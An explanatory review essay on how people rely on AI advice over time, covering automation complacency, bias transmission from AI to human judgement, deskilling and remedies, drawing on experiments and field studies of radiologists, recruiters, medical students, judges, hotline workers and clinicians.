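The checking rule treats *d* as fixed, but research on visual search suggests that it may fall as errors become rarer. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described what is now called the low-prevalence effect. People searching cluttered displays missed about 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find a target stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. The stricter standard has the benefit of reducing false alarms.

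If the same thing happens with AI errors, the radiologist would have less reason to check when errors are rare, and his checks would catch fewer of them. At a 4% error rate and *d* = 0.6, a check saves 2.4 and is worth making. If rarity has lowered *d* to 0.4, it saves only 1.6.

Errors of omission in screening are especially rare. Suppose six women in every 1,000 have cancer and the software misses one cancer in ten. A radiologist who reads 5,000 women's images would encounter only three cancers that the software had missed.

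Whether the low-prevalence effect carries over to AI errors is uncertain. The students who looked at a reading without taking it in behaved much like people who miss a rare target. But accepting the error was no more common after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, and 20 is a short run compared with those in search experiments. Wrong advice also differs from a hidden target, because a false mark on a mammogram shows the reader where to look. The effect seems more likely to carry over to errors of omission, where the AI leaves the problem unmarked.

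A direct test would give two groups of people hundreds of cases with an AI that is wrong on, say, 2% of cases for one group and 20% for the other, and then show both groups the same set of errors. The researchers would also need to record how long people spent checking each case. Without that, if the 2% group missed more errors, it would be hard to tell whether people in that group had chosen to check less or had become worse at checking.

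### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua varied an AI's accuracy and measured recruiters' effort. He hired 181 professional recruiters for an hour to review 44 job applications each and decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. He scored their decisions against the applicants' results in an international skills test. Recruiters worked alone or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or nearly always, and he told those with an AI how accurate it was. They received feedback on the first 12 applications, which were practice, but not on the other 32. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20, depending on how accurate their decisions were.

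The figures below cover those 32 applications and allow for differences between the recruiters.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Decisions that followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, although the title suggests that a good AI makes people stop trying. Recruiters with the 75% AI took ten seconds longer. They didn't open significantly more sections of the applications, so they apparently spent the extra time thinking about the same information, or about whether to believe the AI.

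The evidence that the extra time improved their decisions is weak. The one-point difference in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also combined each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence on a ten-point scale. On that measure, the 75% group did better by about 0.2 points, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). His conclusion that a worse AI can lead to better decisions depends on this second measure.

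Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the recruiters with the 85% AI would have been right far more often if they had simply copied it. He also notes that, besides the percentages, recruiters read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the worse one had performed "well" and made "some". This wording may have changed their behaviour more than the percentages did. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but he is more hopeful about the difference in time.

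Recruiters agreed with the 75%-accurate AI on only 53% of applications, which supports the idea that its description discouraged people from following it. A recruiter who ignored the AI and was right 72.3% of the time, with errors independent of the AI's, would have agreed with it on about 61%.

Dell'Acqua's theory is a version of the checking rule. A person can follow the AI or spend effort *C* on a decision that is certain to be right, so *d* = 1, *L* = 1 and *m* = *C*. The person makes the effort whenever the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds *C*. Decisions are always right if the AI is useless, because everyone makes the effort, or if it is perfect, because nobody needs to. In between, they are sometimes wrong. The theory leaves out that people make mistakes when they check, and so overturn some of the AI's correct advice. Real recruiters who worked alone were wrong on more than a quarter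 of applications, and those with the perfect AI rejected about 15% of its recommendations.

### Telling complacency from fatigue and practice

A person who catches fewer AI errors late in a session may be tired rather than complacent. To tell the two apart, researchers need a group that does the same work for the same length of time without AI, since fatigue should affect both groups.

In the two experiments that had an unaided group, that group showed little fatigue. In the first life-support experiment, students without the aid diagnosed 87% of faults correctly in the first 40 minutes and about 91% over the next three blocks. Dell'Acqua's recruiters without AI took 20.3 seconds per application in the first half of the main task and 20.1 in the second, and their accuracy rose slightly. So fatigue probably doesn't explain why 18 students accepted the wrong diagnosis.

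The recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI sped up relative to the unaided group, taking 12.5 seconds longer than that group in the first half and 7.8 seconds longer in the second. Their accuracy advantage stayed at about three points, so they probably became more efficient rather than careless, though the change in time could also be noise.

People can also seem complacent when practice has made them better at the task. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports on people who checked facts with and without AI help in several waves. Between the first and third waves, their unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then, showing them evidence, which had been the most effective form of AI help, no longer gave a significant benefit. Without an unaided group, the researchers might have attributed the lost benefit to carelessness with the AI's evidence rather than to practice. The study measured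 accuracy, not how carefully people checked the AI, so some carelessness is still possible.

### Remedies

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Later results from Manzey and colleagues suggest that training can work if people see the aid fail. Everyone in their second experiment had been warned that the aid could fail, but those who had also seen it make an error rarely accepted the next one. They didn't take significantly longer over their checks.

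The benefit may be limited to the kind of failure people practise on. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people either experience missed alarms in training or only hear that failures might occur. Those who experienced them monitored the alarms better and made fewer errors of omission, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no better and made just as many errors of commission. A radiologist would therefore need to practise both on cancers the software left unmarked and on harmless tissue it marked.

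Failures in training can also make people too suspicious, as happened to the entomologists who saw an image classifier's errors first. Telling trainees the software's true error rate after the exercise might limit this suspicion. The benefit of one early failure lasted the two hours Manzey and colleagues measured, but it may not last for months.

A hospital could keep showing radiologists AI errors by planting some. It would occasionally insert an old image with a deliberately wrong result, then reveal the error once the radiologist has answered. This would show him how many errors he misses and let the hospital estimate *d*. It could also make checking worthwhile again. If he believes the software is wrong on 3% of images, planting errors on another 1% raises the value of a check from 1.8 to 2.4, assuming that missing a planted error matters to him as much as missing a real one.

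Whether planting errors helps depends on why he had stopped checking. If the real error rate is 3% and he bears the full loss, his new checks save 1.8 per case and cost 2, so the planted errors make matters worse even without counting the time spent on fake cases. If the real rate is 5%, the same checks save 3 per case, which is more than they cost. A hospital should therefore measure how often the software fails on its own patients before planting errors, and it needs a reliable way to keep false results out of real records.

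Holding people accountable for the errors they miss gives them more to lose by missing one. But it can't do much for people who look at an error without noticing it, or who can't recognise one however hard they try, which may be why the bonus in the emissions experiment didn't help. Accountability can also encourage defensive decisions. A radiologist who expects blame for missed cancers but not for needless recalls has reason to recall more women, whatever the software recommends.

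Making checks easier, which lowers *m*, makes checking worthwhile at lower error rates. According to *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), AI hints help when they make an answer easy to verify, for example by narrowing a long text down to one specific hypothesis. They fail when checking the hint takes more effort than answering without it. These results come from 191 items where confidence was low, so they may not apply to routine cases. A hint that directs attention to one place can also draw it away from others. For example, a mark on one part of a mammogram can contribute to a missed cancer elsewhere.

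With selective display, the software shows its advice only when it is fairly sure and leaves the person to decide the remaining cases alone. People would then see fewer wrong recommendations per case, and so would check less. Suppose the software is wrong on 50 of 1,000 images, and a radiologist checks them all and misses 20 of the errors. The hospital then hides the 100 least certain recommendations, which include 23 of the wrong ones. The remaining 900 contain 27 errors, a rate of 3%, so he stops checking and all 27 get through. The seven extra errors add 700 in harm, and skipping 900 checks saves 1,800 in time. The change is worthwhile only if reading the other 100 images without advice adds less than 1,100 in time and mistakes.

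## What people carry into decisions they make without the AI

Suppose the software is down for a day, and the radiologist reads every mammogram alone and makes more mistakes than he did the day before. He may simply lack a useful tool. He may have adopted the software's systematic error, so that he now finds harmless dense tissue suspicious on his own. Researchers call this bias transmission. Or he may have lost some of his skill at finding cancers because the software has been finding them for him.

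His results from the day before aren't enough to tell these apart. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, argue that if people do worse after losing a useful resource, that isn't by itself evidence that using it harmed them. It is better to compare them with similar people who had a different history, such as colleagues who never used the software, because everyone changes through practice, fatigue and forgetting. They call what a person takes away from working with an AI a "residual human state".

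In an invented example, one image in ten shows dense tissue, and the software often marks these images wrongly. A colleague who has never used the software is right on 82% of ordinary images and 62% of dense ones.

| Radiologist's accuracy | Ordinary images | Dense tissue | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the software | 93% | 53% | 89% |
| Without it, if he only lacks the tool | 82% | 62% | 80% |
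| Without it, if he has adopted its error | 82% | 42% | 78% |
| Without it, if he has lost skill | 77% | 57% | 75% |

His accuracy falls by at least nine points in every case, but if losing the tool is the only change, he still does as well as his colleague. If he has also adopted the AI's error, his overall accuracy falls by only two more points, so a hospital could easily miss the error unless it looked at dense images separately. The hospital should also check which kinds of mistakes he makes, because an adopted error would lead to needless recalls of women with dense tissue, while lost skill would probably also lead to missed cancers.

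### Becoming biased while answering first

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. Fifty participants first judged 150 sets alone. For each of the next 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own.

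The AI was an image classifier that called about 65% of sets of faces "more sad". It learned this bias from its training data, 5,000 judgements by earlier participants, who had chosen "more sad" 53% of the time. The classifier exaggerated their slight bias because their judgements were noisy. When the faces give little clue to which label a person chose, the best guess is the more common label. The same classifier reproduced a three-point bias when it was trained on accurate labels with that bias, but it answered "more sad" every time when it was trained on random labels of which 53% were "more sad".

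Participants' own first answers drifted towards the AI's. They chose "more sad" for 49.9% of sets of faces when they worked alone, 50.7% in the first block of 50 with the AI, and 61.4% in the last block. They gave these answers before seeing the AI's response to the same faces, so the influence must have come from earlier trials.

Other participants saw answers from people instead of the AI and showed no significant rise. But the human partners were also less biased than the AI, choosing "more sad" about 55% of the time, so this result doesn't prove that people learn more readily from machines. To separate the effect of the source from the effect of its bias, the researchers told some participants that the AI's answers came from a person, and told others that people's answers came from an AI.

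| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Own "more sad" answers, first to last block | Changed their answer when the partner disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% to 61.4% | 33% |
| AI | Person | 50.5% to 55.3% | 17% |
| People | AI | 49.0% to 54.6% | 32% |
| People | People | 51.5% on average, no significant rise | 11% |

People adopted more bias when the source was more biased and when it was labeled "AI". In the last two rows, both groups saw answers from the same source, but only those who thought it was an AI shifted their own judgments. Glickman and Sharot suggest that participants thought the AI was better than people at the task. If so, their learning was reasonable given what they believed. Someone who trusts a teacher and keeps hearing "more sad" should conclude that she has been calling too many faces happy.

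The faces may have come to look sadder to participants, or participants may have learned that "more sad" was the usual answer and chosen it whenever they were unsure. The share of "more sad" answers isn't enough to tell which happened, but either change would lead to mistakes once the AI was gone.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the bias would last. The AI was there until the end, and participants made each new judgement moments after seeing its previous answer. To measure persistence, the researchers would have had to test the same people without the AI hours or weeks later, and they say this question remains open. When participants were still working alone, they began with a slight lean towards "more sad" (52.2% in the first block) that disappeared over the following blocks, which suggests that such a bias could fade.

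### Systematic errors and random ones

A second experiment compared different kinds of error. Glickman and Sharot had 120 people watch 100 moving dots for one second and estimate what percentage moved from left to right. Participants did this 30 times alone and then 30 times with each of three algorithms. One algorithm was always right, one overestimated by about 25 points on average, and one was off by the same amount on average but in no consistent direction. Participants again answered first. They had to decide how much weight to give the algorithm before they saw its answer, so they had to rely on their general impression of it.

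With the biased algorithm, participants' average overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7. With the accurate one, the typical size of their errors fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. The erratic algorithm had no reliable effect on either measure. Its errors cancelled out over time, so people had no pattern to learn.

These shifts are small next to a 25-point bias, but they grew with exposure. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks. Their bias averaged 5.0 points and rose by about one point per block. Another 50 worked only with the accurate algorithm, and their errors shrank by an average of 3.6 points. The accurate algorithm in effect gave people the correct answer after every trial, and they learned from it, but the biased algorithm's answers looked the same to participants.

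Participants in the main experiment were only partly aware of this influence. They said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally on both of the researchers' measures. A radiologist who doesn't realise the software has changed his judgement has no reason to correct for it.

People can also absorb a bias from AI output that isn't advice. In a third experiment, participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Afterwards they chose the white man 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The question has no correct answer, so this shows a change in judgement rather than a loss of accuracy.

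### Medical students who repeated the AI's error

The AI was present throughout the experiments with faces and dots, but Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) took it away in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*. They asked 86 medical students to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. The students knew the rule, which was simple. In one version, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones and negative otherwise.

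Half of the students classified 60 samples with advice from a simulated AI, and the other half worked alone. The AI was right on 50 samples, but it called all ten samples that were 40% dark and 60% light positive when they were negative. The researchers reversed the colours for some students. Both groups then classified 25 new samples without AI. Nobody told them whether their answers were right.

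| Type of sample | Students who had the AI | Students who never had it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% dark, with the AI's wrong advice on screen | 35% wrong | 1% wrong |
| 40% dark, after the AI was gone | 26% wrong | 1% wrong |
| Other samples with a right answer, after the AI was gone | under 1% wrong | 2% wrong |
| Half dark and half light, after the AI was gone | 76% gave the answer that fitted the AI's error | 39% |

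Roughly three-quarters of the students' extra errors remained after the AI's advice disappeared from the screen. If they had merely been following the advice, their error rate would have returned to about 1%. They also made the same error on evenly split samples, which the AI had never shown them. Students who thought the AI had been more helpful made more of these errors when they worked alone.

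The researchers' statistical tests treat every answer as independent, but each student gave several, so the results are less certain than the tests suggest. The gap between 26% and 1% is too large for this to matter much. The small advantage on the other samples is less certain.

Vicente and Matute had already found the same effect in 2023 with people from the general population. The medical students showed it too, though they might have been expected to take more care because they were training to diagnose patients. However, the task was artificial and so easy that students without the AI rarely made mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a case study from a real clinic by Kwong and others, in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions.

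### When a shifted criterion looks like learning

The students who had used the AI did much worse on one kind of sample and slightly better on others. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that one change could explain both results, so the students need not have learned one thing from the AI's errors and another from its correct advice. Suppose a student's eyesight and understanding of the disease stay the same, but she moves her cutoff for calling a sample positive from 50% dark to somewhat below 40%. She would then get the 40% samples wrong and call the evenly split ones positive. She would also make fewer mistakes on the 60% samples, because they are further from her cutoff.

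A person's response criterion is how much evidence she needs before she says "positive". People can easily mistake a change in this criterion for a change in skill, as a second study of medical students shows. Cabitza and Vicente (2026) gave students simulated diagnoses, some of which depended on a criterion the researchers kept hidden. One group received AI advice, another received advice with the AI's confidence, and a third also learned after each case whether the student and the AI had been right. All three groups then worked without AI.

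Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data from the 221 students in these groups. On cases that depended on the hidden criterion, students who had received feedback did 7.8 percentage points better than those who had received advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 15.1) and 9.6 points better than the group with confidence information (3.1 to 16.1).

| Unaided accuracy | Advice | Advice and confidence | Feedback |
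|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cases with the hidden criterion | 48% | 46% | 56% |
| 40 cases with known criteria | 78% | 80% | 74% |
| All 70 cases | 65% | 66% | 66% |

Cabitza and Vicente concluded that students had learned the hidden criterion. But the correct answer to all 30 of those cases was "positive", so anyone who said "positive" more often would have scored higher on them without learning anything about the disease. The feedback group's lower accuracy on the other 40 cases fits this explanation, and its overall accuracy was about the same as everyone else's. Still, the data don't rule out real learning. The study also assigned students to groups by month of birth rather than at random, though it is hard to see why that would affect their diagnoses.

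A fairer test would include equally doubtful cases where the right answer is "negative". Suppose a radiologist who has worked with AI for a year now catches 85% of cancers without it, up from 80%. If he still calls back 5% of healthy women for more tests, he has become better at telling cancer from harmless tissue. If he now calls back 9% of them, he may only have become more willing to call women back. Counting only the cancers he found would show the same improvement in both cases.

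### How long an adopted error might last

The medical students went from the assisted samples to the unaided ones without a break, and an online version of the same task took about 14 minutes. Vicente and colleagues call for tests after a "washout" period, a gap in which any temporary effect could wear off. Without such a test, we don't know whether the students would still have made the AI's error the next day.

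The nearest evidence comes from an experiment in which an AI corrected errors instead of spreading them. Corbett and Tangen (2026) recruited 375 people who firmly believed a misconception about psychology. Some talked to an AI that argued against the misconception, some talked to an AI about a neutral subject, and others read a textbook passage. Everyone rated their belief from 0 to 100 immediately afterwards, ten days later and two months later.

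In the reanalysis by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, belief in the misconception was initially 36.6 points lower among people who'd had the corrective conversation than in the neutral group, and still 20.8 points lower after two months. Only 6.0 points of that 15.8-point narrowing came from belief rising in the corrected group. The other 9.8 came from belief falling in the neutral group, although no one had argued with them. Part of that fall may be a statistical effect, since the researchers had picked each person's most strongly held misconception, and extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time. A fifth of the neutral group had also dropped out by the two-month point.

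One conversation with an AI can change what people believe for at least two months. A rule about tissue samples that people learned without noticing might fade faster, because nobody argued for it, or more slowly, because people won't reconsider a rule they don't know they have learned.

### Evidence that skill fades, and that it grows

Bias transmission requires an AI that makes systematic errors, but skill can fade from lack of practice even if the AI is always right.

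The evidence from working doctors comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that after doctors began using AI routinely, they detected adenomas less often in examinations without AI than before. The fall of about 6% that the *International AI Safety Report* describes comes from this study.

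The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may have caused the fall in the adenoma detection rate. That rate depends on how many patients have an adenoma and how good doctors are at finding it. If 40% of patients have an adenoma and doctors find it in 80% of those patients, the detection rate is 32%. The rate falls to 28% if doctors find it in only 70% of them, but also if doctors are as good as ever and only 35% of the patients they examine without AI have an adenoma. That could happen if clinics began sending higher-risk patients to the rooms with AI. Doctors might also have been more tired or rushed in the later period. A randomised trial could settle this by giving some doctors AI for several months, giving others none, and then having both groups examine similar patients without it.

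Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a large classroom experiment in high-school mathematics. Some classes practised with a standard chatbot built on GPT, some with a tutoring version that guided them through the work, and the rest without AI. All the students then took an exam on similar problems without AI. During practice, the standard chatbot raised scores by 13.7 percentage points and the tutor by 36.1. On the exam, students who had used the standard chatbot scored 5.4 points lower than students who had practised without AI, and those who had used the tutor scored 0.4 points lower.

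The 5.4-point loss was statistically significant in the original analysis, but Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues conclude that it is uncertain. The data cover 2,848 student sessions in only 44 classrooms, and students in the same classroom share a teacher and other conditions, so their scores are not independent. With methods suited to so few classrooms, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 12.4 points to a gain of 1.5. Six of the 13 classes with the standard chatbot had teachers who taught no other kind of class, so the chatbot's effect is hard to separate from the teacher's. Without the adjustment for teachers, the estimated loss in the reanalysis shrank to 2.0 points.

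The tutor result is more secure and perhaps more useful. Students did far better on practice problems with the tutor than without AI, but when they worked alone minutes later, they had no detectable advantage. The interval for the later comparison runs from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 3.3, so a large lasting benefit is unlikely. A school that judged the tutor by practice scores would have greatly overestimated how much its students had learned.

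The students took the exam right after practice, so the experiment did not test whether skills fade over months. They were also still learning, and failing to acquire a skill is different from losing one. An experienced radiologist may regain a lost skill quickly with practice, while a trainee who has always had the software may never have learned to work without it.

AI can also build skill. Lira and colleagues (2025) found that people wrote better without help after practising with AI. Vicente and colleagues cite research finding that human Go players' own decisions became more accurate after a superhuman AI player appeared. One plausible reason is that both AIs gave people good examples to imitate. Imitation also led the medical students to an error, so the quality of the examples probably matters a great deal.

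### Why lost skill makes later AI errors worse

A person who has lost skill may keep making good decisions as long as the AI is right. Suppose the AI is right on 95% of 2,000 images. A radiologist with full skill catches 60 of its 100 errors, and one whose skill has faded catches 40. If both accept all of its correct advice, the loss of skill leads to 20 more wrong decisions, or one image in a hundred, which few hospitals would notice.

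Then the hospital buys a new scanner, and the software is wrong on 15% of the new images, which is 300 errors. The skilled radiologist catches 180 of them and the other radiologist catches 120, so the same loss of skill now leads to 60 more wrong decisions. If the software fails altogether, the lost skill affects all 2,000 images.

An adopted bias poses a different danger because it affects the cases where the AI needs correcting. Students who had never used the AI would have disagreed with it on nearly every sample it got wrong. Students who had used it gave its wrong answer 26% of the time when working without it. A radiologist who adopted a bias this way would also find that his readings match the software's more often, and might take this as proof of its accuracy.

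A second radiologist who reads the same mammogram may not help if both have learned the software's error. If each wrongly recalls 1% of women with dense tissue, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly recall the same woman only once in 10,000 cases. If learning the software's error raises each radiologist's rate to 26%, both will wrongly recall about 7% of these women.

### Remedies

Vicente and Matute, working at the University of Deusto in Spain and elsewhere, tested whether a warning can prevent bias transmission. In their first experiment, 175 university students did the tissue task with the biased AI. Before starting, some read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and some nothing about its accuracy. The first two messages contain the same information. (The AI was in fact wrong 16.7% of the time.)

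| What students read | Errors on samples the AI got wrong, with its advice | Errors on the same kind of sample, alone afterwards | Errors on equally hard samples the AI got right, alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 5% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% | 3% |
| Nothing | 29% | 19% | 3% |

Students who had read "20% wrong" ended up with almost no bias, since they did about equally well on both kinds of sample. However, the groups differed significantly only in the second half of the assisted phase, and the differences once students worked alone could have been due to chance. So this experiment is better evidence that the warning stopped students from following wrong advice than that it stopped them from repeating the AI's error on their own.

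The second experiment, with 198 adults recruited online, gives clearer support. Half read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. On the samples the AI got wrong, the warned group made errors about 17% of the time with its advice and 14% afterwards, without it. The unwarned group made errors about 30% and 28% of the time. The overall difference between the groups was statistically significant, with no sign that it shrank once the AI was gone. The earlier experiments with general warnings had no unwarned group for comparison.

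The warnings did not significantly change how people classified the evenly split samples in either experiment, so they may not stop an adopted error from spreading to new cases. In a third experiment, Vicente and Matute found that people who used the AI after a warning still made more errors than people who had no AI. The AI's mistakes in this task were easy to spot for anyone who looked, so warnings may help less where errors are hard to recognise.

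Knowing how often the AI is wrong is also not enough. In the first experiment, students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%. This was the closest estimate of the three groups, but these students made the most errors.

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice does not protect them from picking up its bias. Everyone in the experiments with faces and dots answered first and still became biased. But a record of first answers can reveal the bias. If a radiologist's first judgements show that he is calling back more and more women with harmless dense tissue, and those of colleagues without the software show no such trend, the hospital has an early sign that he is adopting the software's error.

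Feedback during training should help, because people learn directly that the AI's answer was wrong. The medical students who repeated the AI's error never received any. But nobody has shown that feedback prevents bias transmission. In Cabitza and Vicente's experiment, feedback changed what people did later without AI, though perhaps only by making them readier to say "positive". Feedback should therefore cover both sick and healthy patients, because a trainee who hears only about missed cancers will learn to call more women back for further tests.

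If unused skills deteriorate, as Bainbridge argued, the obvious remedy is regular practice without AI. None of these studies tested this, so how much practice people need is unknown. Practice may also do little to correct a bias learned from the AI unless people find out the right answers. The medical students classified 25 samples without the AI and kept making its error because no one told them they were wrong.

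If a radiologist is right on 89% of images with the software and 80% without it, practising without it on 100 images from current patients each month would lead to about nine extra wrong decisions. A hospital could avoid these errors by having him practise on old mammograms with known outcomes, which would take only his time. It could choose more of the dense images that the software tends to get wrong, and tell him the answer after each one.

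## What has been observed over weeks, months and years of use

Most of the experiments described so far lasted minutes or hours. Courts, child welfare offices and clinics have used computerised advisers for years, and their records show what professionals do when the decisions are real. But these records are harder to interpret, because the organisations rarely assign the adviser at random and often can't tell which advice was wrong.

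| Setting | Length of observation | Comparison | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felony sentencing in Virginia | Up to 20 years | Defendants just above and just below a cutoff in the risk score | Jail and prison sentences |
| Child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | 17 months with the tool, 19 months before it | Calls with correct and incorrect risk scores | Whether workers ordered an investigation |
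| Primary care in and around New York City | 3.5 years | Clinicians who received more and fewer alerts | Share of alerts accepted |
| Personal advice from a chatbot | Three weeks | People randomly assigned to different chatbots or none | Preference for AI advice, satisfaction with social life |

None of these studies knew the right answer for every decision, so they are more informative about reliance than about decision quality.

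### Judges and risk scores

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, such as drug offences and theft, if the state's guidelines called for jail or prison. When the score fell below a cutoff, the judge received a recommendation to impose a different punishment. Judges could ignore the recommendation.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just above the cutoff with those just below it. The groups were very similar except for the recommendation, so it probably explains any difference in their sentences. Defendants just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer.

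This gap was largest in the first two years of statewide use. It then shrank, and in most later periods the researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero. The share of low-scoring defendants whom judges diverted also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% in the years up to 2017.

The fall in diversions is weaker evidence of fading reliance because it has no comparison group. Diversions would also have fallen if courts had become harsher overall while judges trusted the scores as much as before. The gap at the cutoff largely avoids this problem, since harsher courts would affect defendants on both sides of the cutoff.

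Stevenson and Doleac suggest two reasons for the decline. The tool may have got more attention when it was new and judges were being trained on it, or judges may have tried it and not found it useful. One-sided feedback could also have contributed. A judge may hear about a "low-risk" defendant who reoffends after a diversion, but can't find out whether a defendant in prison would have stayed out of trouble. Judges also told the researchers that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who wouldn't have. Over time, both could make judges less willing to divert people, but the study didn't test this.

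It isn't clear that judges made worse decisions by relying on the scores less. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending even when judges used them most. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), the published version of their paper, also reports no detectable gains in public safety or fall in incarceration.

Judges also had reasons to disagree with the recommendations. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while five or more previous incarcerations as an adult added only nine. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, and judges diverted defendants under 23 more often than older ones with the same score. A judge can believe a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think prison is the wrong sentence. This makes underreliance hard to identify, because sentences depend on more than the risk of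 reoffending, which is all the score predicts.

Stevenson found a similar decline in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a score for the risk that a defendant will be rearrested or miss court if released before trial. The scores' effect on release was small and faded as judges returned to their old habits. This was a comparison over time, so other changes in the courts could explain part of the result.

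Statewide averages can also hide large differences between judges. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports "tremendous variation" in how closely judges in the two states followed the recommendations. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the score. One remarked, "I also don't go to psychics." A decline in the average could mean that most judges used the scores a little less, or that a few stopped using them altogether.

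A field experiment by Imai and colleagues looked more directly at whether advice in one case affects later ones. The researchers randomised which of a judge's pretrial release cases came with an algorithm's assessment. They found no evidence that seeing the assessment in some cases changed the judge's decisions in others (spillover). But *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) notes that Imai and colleagues acknowledged their test may have had too little statistical power. The result therefore doesn't rule out a gradual change in how the judge decided.

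### Call workers and faulty scores

A technical fault in Allegheny County gave researchers a chance to see what professionals do when a score is wrong, which Virginia's records don't show. Workers at the county's child abuse hotline decide whether each call needs an investigation. In August 2016 they began to see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later enter foster care or be the subject of another call. If the score for foster care risk was 18 or more, the software labelled the investigation "mandatory", though a worker could still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

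The fault fed some wrong information into the model, often a zero where a family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. They covered the period up to December 2017 and left out calls that the law required the county to investigate. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

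Workers did respond to the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have deserved a "mandatory" label. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such calls, and the increase lasted. The share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the county had no capacity for more.

But workers didn't always follow the scores. They investigated 66% of the calls with a "mandatory" label, and 57% of those where the label was wrong. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls whose risk the software had underestimated and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose risk had been underestimated, compared with 15% of the others, so the workers' concern seems to have been justified.

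Workers investigated 57% of the calls with a wrong label, but overreliance may not be the reason. Many of those calls probably had correct scores only slightly below the threshold, and workers might have investigated them anyway. De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't reproduce the fault for calls from before August 2016, so they couldn't measure how many investigations the wrong labels caused.

Workers may also have made good decisions without noticing that any score was wrong. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct information. A worker who saw several earlier reports about a family might have ordered an investigation regardless of the score.

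The study also defines a wrong score as one that differs from what the model should have displayed. A model that works as designed can still be wrong about a family, and workers might be worse at correcting those errors because the records they read would contain the same misleading information.

Still, the results count against the general claim that professionals defer to software. In the tissue task, medical students followed wrong advice about a third of the time, even though they could see the evidence against it. The call workers, by contrast, had previously done the job without a score and were making decisions about real children.

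People may correct some errors more readily than others, a difference that a single override rate would hide. Call workers responded strongly when the score was too low, but when it was too high they responded similarly only in the highest range. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts, where people had miscalculated recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient than those that were mistakenly harsh.

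### Clinicians and repeated alerts

Clinicians often receive advice as alerts that interrupt their work, and they reject most of it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Researchers often blame alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alerts after receiving many.

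This could happen because clinicians cannot cope with the number of alerts they get at once, or because they gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations using records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 doctors and nurse practitioners. The software followed fixed rules, such as reminding the clinician about a yearly flu vaccine, so it was simpler than a modern AI adviser. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about one in five.

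A clinician's acceptance rate was 30% lower in relative terms for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each additional five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. A repeat was a reminder that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders.

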